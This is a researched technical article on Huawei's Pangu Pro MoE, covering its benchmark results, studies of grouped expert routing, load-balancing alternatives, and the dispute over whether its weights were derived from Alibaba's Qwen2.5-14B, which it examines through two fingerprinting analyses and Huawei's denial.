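| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 73.7 | 68.2 |
| SuperGPQA | graduate-level questions in many fields | 54.8 | 49.8 |
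| C-Eval | Chinese examination questions | 91.1 | 89.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 59.6 | 62.6 |
| MBPP+ | programming | 80.2 | 82.0 |

Pro leads on 10 of the report's 17 tests, mainly knowledge tests, and trails on most of the programming and competition mathematics tests. The team ran the rival models itself, through their public interfaces or on its own machines, so this comparison is better controlled than Ultra's with DeepSeek-R1. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so Pro's lead on it is well beyond what chance would produce. On AIME 2025, Pro trails by less than one problem out of 30.

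Before fine-tuning, Pro had the best score among five base models on 11 of 19 tests. The team lists Qwen3-32B's base model as one of the rivals, but labels the corresponding scores as those of the older Qwen2.5-32B.

A model trained with MoGE can thus compete with good models of its class, but this does not show whether it would have been better without the rule. Other researchers have since tested that question on smaller models.

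### Controlled tests of grouped routing

In *TerraceMoE*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model under four routing rules, four times each, on 63 billion tokens. The model has 128 experts in 8 groups of 16 and uses eight experts per token. Taking one expert from each group, as MoGE does, allows 0.30% of the possible sets of eight, close to the 0.38% allowed in Pangu Pro.

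| Routing rule | Increase in prediction loss over free top-8 (nats) |
|---|---|
| Eight experts from at most four groups | 0.0019 |
| Two experts from each of four groups | 0.0037 |
| One expert from each of eight groups (MoGE) | 0.0090 |

MoGE raised the loss more than the other rules did, and the loss rose in every run. The increase is still small, equivalent to a 0.9% rise in perplexity, a common measure of a model's uncertainty about the next token. Dropping tokens did about as much harm to the Pangu team's pilot model with 64 experts. It's unclear from this test how the increase would change in a model of Pro's size or over trillions of tokens.

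*Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) found no such drawback. In a language model of about one billion parameters, perplexity was 2.977 with MoGE and 2.985 with ordinary routing. Repeated runs varied by about 0.025, or about 0.8%, so the test could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Xue and colleagues measured. The test's restriction on routing was also milder, because choosing one expert from each of four pairs still allows 16 of the 70 possible sets of four.

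MoGE spread the load more evenly over the experts, but within many pairs the router kept choosing one expert much more often than the other. Molodtsov and colleagues also warn that separate groups may learn much the same skills, since every group processes every token. The Pangu team argues that Pro's experts are not redundant, based, as for Ultra, on how often experts are selected together. This evidence is indirect, because two experts can do similar things without often working on the same token.

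To counter these problems, Molodtsov and colleagues added penalties that push the router towards using fewer experts and spreading its weight across groups. Perplexity fell to 2.947, and a forward pass took 42.3 ms, compared with 48.0 ms with ungrouped routing. This is direct evidence that grouping can save time, though the model was small.

Experts can also be grouped to improve quality. *DivMoE* (2026), a method for building an MoE model out of existing models, assigns each group one subject area and lets a token use at most one expert from each group, to combine different kinds of knowledge. How much such a rule hurts quality may therefore depend on which experts share a group.

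### Other ways to deal with uneven load

DeepSeek-V2 uses device-limited routing, which confines each token to experts on a few devices, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. This reduces traffic but doesn't equalise the load, since the router can still send many tokens to the same devices. MoGE does equalise it, but when each device holds one group, every token goes to every device. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since removed its limit on how many nodes each token can be sent to and redesigned its parallelism to keep training efficient.

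Bias-based balancing, which DeepSeek-V3 introduced on a large scale, lets the router choose any combination of experts. The router adds a bias to each expert's score before choosing, and training lowers the bias of overused experts and raises that of underused ones. In tests with 64 experts, *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control* (2026) finds that biases restore balance after the training data changes, while an auxiliary loss gives better predictions but becomes less balanced after the change. MoGE's balance between devices cannot deteriorate in this way, which matters for a service that may suddenly receive mostly requests for code.

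That guarantee applies to each token separately, and balancing load this strictly can be harmful. *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026) reports that the number of tokens over which a method enforces balance matters more than the choice of method, and that tight local limits on each expert's load prevent experts from specialising. MoGE is less strict because it fixes only the load of each group and lets the router choose freely among the experts within it.

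Engineers can also balance the load without changing the router, by moving work between devices. *Least-Loaded Expert Parallelism* (2026) describes a system that sends excess tokens to less busy GPUs, along with the weights of the experts they need. It acts on the current batch, whereas Ultra's planner relies on a forecast, but copying weights takes time. According to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also achieves perfect balance in its communication software.

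Such methods suit very large deployments, where MoGE has a basic limit. If each expert stays whole, a token that uses eight experts can occupy at most eight devices. On 64 devices with one expert each, the other 56 are idle for that token under any routing rule. Similarly, according to an unsigned page on Kimi's website, the earlier Kimi K2 has no expert groups because its devices hold at most one expert each, so grouping cannot balance the load across them.

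## The open release, the charge of copying Qwen, and the models that followed

Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, about a month after the technical report. Within days, an anonymous group used the weights to argue that the model was derived from Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model from Alibaba.

### What Huawei released

The weights appeared on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site, with basic inference code and tools for large MoE models, according to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*. In *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model After Allegations of Copying Alibaba's*, zhangxinyue (2025) reports that Huawei presented the release as a way to strengthen its AI ecosystem. The Decoder's list includes no training code or training data, so outsiders could run and inspect Pro but could not repeat its training.

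Ultra's weights were public by 15 October 2025, when Huawei released version 1.1 along with an eight-bit copy that needs about half the memory. GitCode's *openharmony-models* lists better use of external tools and fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) among the improvements over version 1.0. Version 1.1 reasons at length by default, but users can get a quicker answer by adding a marker to the end of a message.

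Huawei released Pro under its own licence, the Pangu Model License Agreement. A copy of the model card on Hugging Face, *盘古 Pro MoE*, describes the licence as intended to permit use and promote the development of AI, and refers readers to a separate file for the terms. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone modify the model and distribute the result, even commercially, if they keep the copyright notices and mark the files they changed. Pro's model card gives 15 trillion tokens of pretraining data, two trillion more than the technical report gives.

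Neither *Pangu Pro MoE* nor *Pangu Ultra MoE* includes a safety evaluation, such as a test of how often the model helps with dangerous requests. The reinforcement learning rewards they describe concern correctness, preference and format. Pro's model card gives no safety results either, and it disclaims any guarantee that the output is accurate or safe. The card's sample code starts with an instruction to obey the law, avoid violent, sexual, terrorist or discriminatory content, and refuse requests for it, but anyone who runs the model can delete that instruction. Huawei's October announcement of Ultra 1.1 covers installation and use, and also gives no safety results.

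### The HonestAGI fingerprint

An entity called HonestAGI posted its analysis on GitHub on 4 July, according to The Star. In the accompanying paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) propose a model fingerprint, a statistic meant to show whether one model descends from another. They conclude that Huawei made Pro by upcycling, which means building an MoE model from the weights of an existing dense model instead of from random weights.

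The fingerprint uses four matrices from the attention part of each layer. The query and key matrices help determine which earlier tokens a token draws on, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix passes the result on. The method has five steps:

1. For every layer, calculate the standard deviation of all the numbers in each of the four matrices.
2. Arrange the values by depth, which gives four curves per model. Pro's curves have 48 points each.
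3. Rescale every curve to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. If the models have different numbers of layers, stretch the shorter curve by linear interpolation.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two models' curves for each type of matrix.

For matrix type $M$ and models $A$ and $B$ with $L$ layers, this amounts to

$$\sigma_l^M = \mathrm{std}(M_l), \qquad \rho^M = \mathrm{corr}\Big(\big(\sigma_{1}^M,\ldots,\sigma_{L}^M\big)_A,\ \big(\sigma_{1}^M,\ldots,\sigma_{L}^M\big)_B\Big)$$

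Reordering the rows or columns of a matrix leaves its standard deviation unchanged, so reordering would not hide a copy. But the method compares only the shapes of the curves. Suppose the standard deviations in three successive layers are 0.020, 0.030 and 0.040 in one model and 0.010, 0.011 and 0.012 in another. Both sequences rise in equal steps, so their correlation is 1, even if the models have no weights in common.

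The correlations between Pro and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, with 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. In a comparison of twelve models, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also checked models with known parents. Nvidia's fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B had almost the same curves as the original. The curves of two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B were also close to the original's, and those of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B were close to those of the dense model with 1.8 billion parameters from which Alibaba had upcycled it.

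Only the last of these resembles the history that Yoon and colleagues allege for Pro. The others are fine-tuned models, and Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that tests on such models can create a false sense of safety because detection is much easier with them.

The comparison also gives little idea of how often the method would lead to a false accusation of copying. Twelve models make 66 pairs, many of them from the same company. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, and the paper doesn't separate pairs that share weights from pairs that share only a developer's methods. Neighbouring layers often have similar values, so 48 points on a curve provide less evidence than 48 independent measurements would. According to zhangxinyue, commenters on Chinese forums objected more generally that standard deviations cannot establish that two models are related.

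Yoon and colleagues found a similar match in the feed-forward matrices, which in Pro belong to the experts. They give no correlations for this comparison and use only one control pair, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2-57B-A14B. The bibliography also suggests haste, since three entries have consecutive identification numbers that look like placeholders. That doesn't affect the calculations, which anyone with the public weights can repeat. But Yoon and colleagues go beyond the calculations when they accuse Huawei of fabrication and suppose that core contributors probably knew, because standard deviations cannot show what anyone knew.

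Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, combine the same type of fingerprint with three other comparisons of weights. On 15 public models with documented origins, their tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases that had one, and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. They treat a correlation as meaningful only when compared with the values for unrelated models, and they complain that people argued about the figure of 0.927 for days without that comparison. However, they cite Yoon and colleagues for the range of 0.3 to 0.7, so their paper does not independently support it.

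### Shared dimensions and shared code

Pro has the same basic dimensions as Qwen2.5-14B:

| | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 48 |
| Hidden size | 5,120 | 5,120 |
| Query heads | 40 | 40 |
| Key-value heads | 8 | 8 |
| Vocabulary (tokens) | 153,376 | 151,665 |
| Feed-forward part of each layer | 64 routed and 4 shared experts | one dense network |

Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. Because all four dimensions are equal, Huawei could have reused Qwen's attention matrices without resizing them. The Pangu team says it chose Pro's shape with a simulator. The match is weak evidence of copying, because the hidden size and head counts are a common combination. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B also have them, though with 64 and 40 layers respectively.

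zhangxinyue reports that HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's code that reads "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". The line shows that Huawei reused Alibaba's code. It doesn't show where the weights came from, since they are in separate files. The code specifies which operations the model performs, and a developer can run it with weights trained from a random start. The Apache licence requires anyone who redistributes the code to keep such notices, so Huawei was right to leave the line in.

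### Huawei's denial

Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that Pro was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star, and that the team had developed and trained it independently. Yicai quotes the lab as saying that some basic components drew on open-source code, including code from other language models, and that Huawei had followed the licences and marked the copyrights.

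Neither article mentions training records or early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). These would support the denial most directly, because the first checkpoints of a model that started from random weights should not resemble Qwen. The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* reports that HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub but is still available in a web archive. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July.

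### A direct comparison of the weights

In August, Zhang (2025) ran a stronger test in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, comparing the weights themselves instead of their standard deviations, starting with the embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. In both Pro and Qwen2.5-14B, the list has 5,120 positions, called channels. Two models trained from different random starting weights may learn similar relations between words, but there is no reason to expect corresponding channels to hold the same information.

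Zhang took the 101,486 tokens that the two vocabularies have in common and calculated the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. The next step was to pair the channels of the two models one to one so as to match that rotation as closely as possible:

$$\tilde{U} = \arg\max_{X\ \text{orthogonal}} \mathrm{Tr}\big(E'^{\top}E\,X^{\top}\big), \qquad c = \max_{P}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(P\,\tilde{U}^{\top}\big), \qquad p \lesssim n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

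$E$ and $E'$ are the two sets of embeddings, $\tilde{U}$ is the best rotation, $P$ is any one-to-one pairing of channels, and $n$ is the number of channels. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. If one model's channels are a reordering of the other's, $c$ equals $n$. If the models are unrelated, the rotation is random and $c$ is small. The value $p$ estimates the probability of getting a $c$ this high by chance, and the factor $n!$ accounts for the number of possible pairings.

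For Pro and Qwen2.5-14B, $c$ was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120. By the same formula, unrelated models of this size would rarely exceed about 280. The table below compares this with Zhang's results for pairs whose history is known. Its last column gives $c$ as a share of $n$, calculated from the published $p$-values and the models' hidden sizes.

| Pair | Relation | Published $p$ | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
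| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | further training | $10^{-3{,}622{,}265}$ | over 99% |
| Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE | disputed | $10^{-3{,}222{,}373}$ | 75% |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | heavy further training | $10^{-1{,}384{,}545}$ | 71% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | upcycling | $10^{-361{,}049}$ | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | unrelated | not significant | – |

Pro's embeddings are therefore closer to those of Qwen2.5-14B than Alibaba's own upcycled model is to its documented parent. The $p$-values deserve little weight because they assume that the rotation between unrelated models is perfectly random, and Zhang warns that rounding errors could make the true values much larger. But rounding errors could not plausibly explain the difference between 280 and 3,862.

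Similar training text, one possible defence, is unlikely to explain why Pro resembles Qwen. Zhang tested the effect of data by training four models of 291 million parameters, using two random starts and two datasets. Models with the same start matched even when their data differed, but sharing only the data did not produce a match. These models are much smaller than Pro, but large unrelated pairs such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 didn't match either. A shared random start is also an unlikely explanation, because Pro's vocabulary differs from Qwen's and the same sequence of random numbers would have gone to different tokens.

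Zhang found similarly strong matches in the attention matrices and between Pro's shared experts and Qwen's feed-forward network. The feed-forward estimate is less reliable because similar units can emerge independently. Together with the embeddings, these parts hold about 7.8 billion parameters, or 11% of Pro's total and nearly half of those it activates for each token. The origin of the routed experts, which hold most of the weights, is unresolved.

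The channels appear in a different order in the two models, and Zhang classifies the case as "comprehensive obfuscation". Reordering channels consistently throughout a model doesn't change its answers, and ordinary training would not be expected to do it. If the reconstruction is right, someone probably reordered them deliberately, but it isn't possible to tell from the weights who did it or why.

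The test is symmetrical, so it cannot show which model was derived from the other. Zhang infers the direction from the dates, since Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B about nine months before Pro. The test also cannot rule out that Pro started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B rather than the original. Even so, Zhang's result is much harder to reconcile with Huawei's denial than the 0.927 correlation is, and it makes reuse of Qwen weights the more likely explanation. The result comes from one researcher, but others can check it on an ordinary PC.

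If Huawei did start from Qwen, the Apache licence allowed it to, as long as it included the required notices. Its fault would be omitting the credit and misdescribing the training. Huawei could still have trained the model on 13 trillion further tokens with Ascend chips, so its speed measurements could still be valid. Pro's benchmark scores, however, would partly reflect Alibaba's training. None of this evidence concerns Ultra, which has different dimensions and whose weights neither Zhang nor Yoon and colleagues tested.

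### How outsiders judged training on Ascend

Views of Huawei's progress depend partly on which Nvidia chip is used for comparison. The Decoder cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who put the newer Ascend 910C less than a year behind the H20, compared with two years for the 910B. The H20 is a deliberately weakened chip, however, so it is an easy standard to meet. The Decoder adds that China had nothing to match Blackwell, Nvidia's more advanced chip generation.

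The same article describes Huawei's chips as a way around US restrictions, but also mentions a report that DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model because it couldn't get enough H20s. If that report is correct, at least one leading Chinese developer could not simply switch to Ascend in mid-2025. Huawei's models are evidence that training on Ascend is possible, but they don't show that other developers can do it as cheaply or as quickly as on Nvidia chips. Yoon and colleagues suggest that pressure to prove the chips' worth gave Huawei a motive to start from an existing model, but this is speculation rather than evidence.

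Pro is no longer the only evidence that Ascend chips can train large models, since TeleChat3-MoE's developers have also reported training very large models on them. Huawei has said that most of its computing power goes to other Chinese companies, so the size of its own models is a poor measure of how much training in China runs on Ascend chips.

### openPangu-2.0 and 2.1

In June 2026, Huawei began its next generation of models with the 92-billion-parameter openPangu-2.0-Flash. The 505-billion-parameter openPangu-2.0-Pro followed in July and the training code in September. That code covers a part of the process that the 2025 release of Pangu Pro MoE had left out.

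According to Open Source For You's *Huawei open sources 505B openPangu AI drops weights and code* (2026), Huawei says it pretrained 2.0-Pro entirely on Ascend 910B chips, without Nvidia GPUs. The article suggests that, if confirmed, this would make 2.0-Pro the first open-weight model of more than 500 billion parameters trained this way. Ultra is a stronger candidate, because Huawei had released the weights of that 718-billion-parameter model nine months earlier and also described it as trained on Ascend.

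The new model activates 18 billion parameters per token, or 3.6% of its total, compared with 5.4% in Ultra. By the usual rule of thumb, training it takes less than half as much computation as training Ultra on the same number of tokens. It can process up to 512,000 tokens at once. Users are also converting it to run on Nvidia GPUs, so people without Huawei hardware may be able to use it.

Open Source For You describes the design only as a mixture of experts, so it is unclear whether Huawei kept MoGE. The activated share alone doesn't show whether it did, since MoGE works with any number of experts that divides evenly into groups. Huawei released a successor, openPangu-2.1-Pro, in November 2026.
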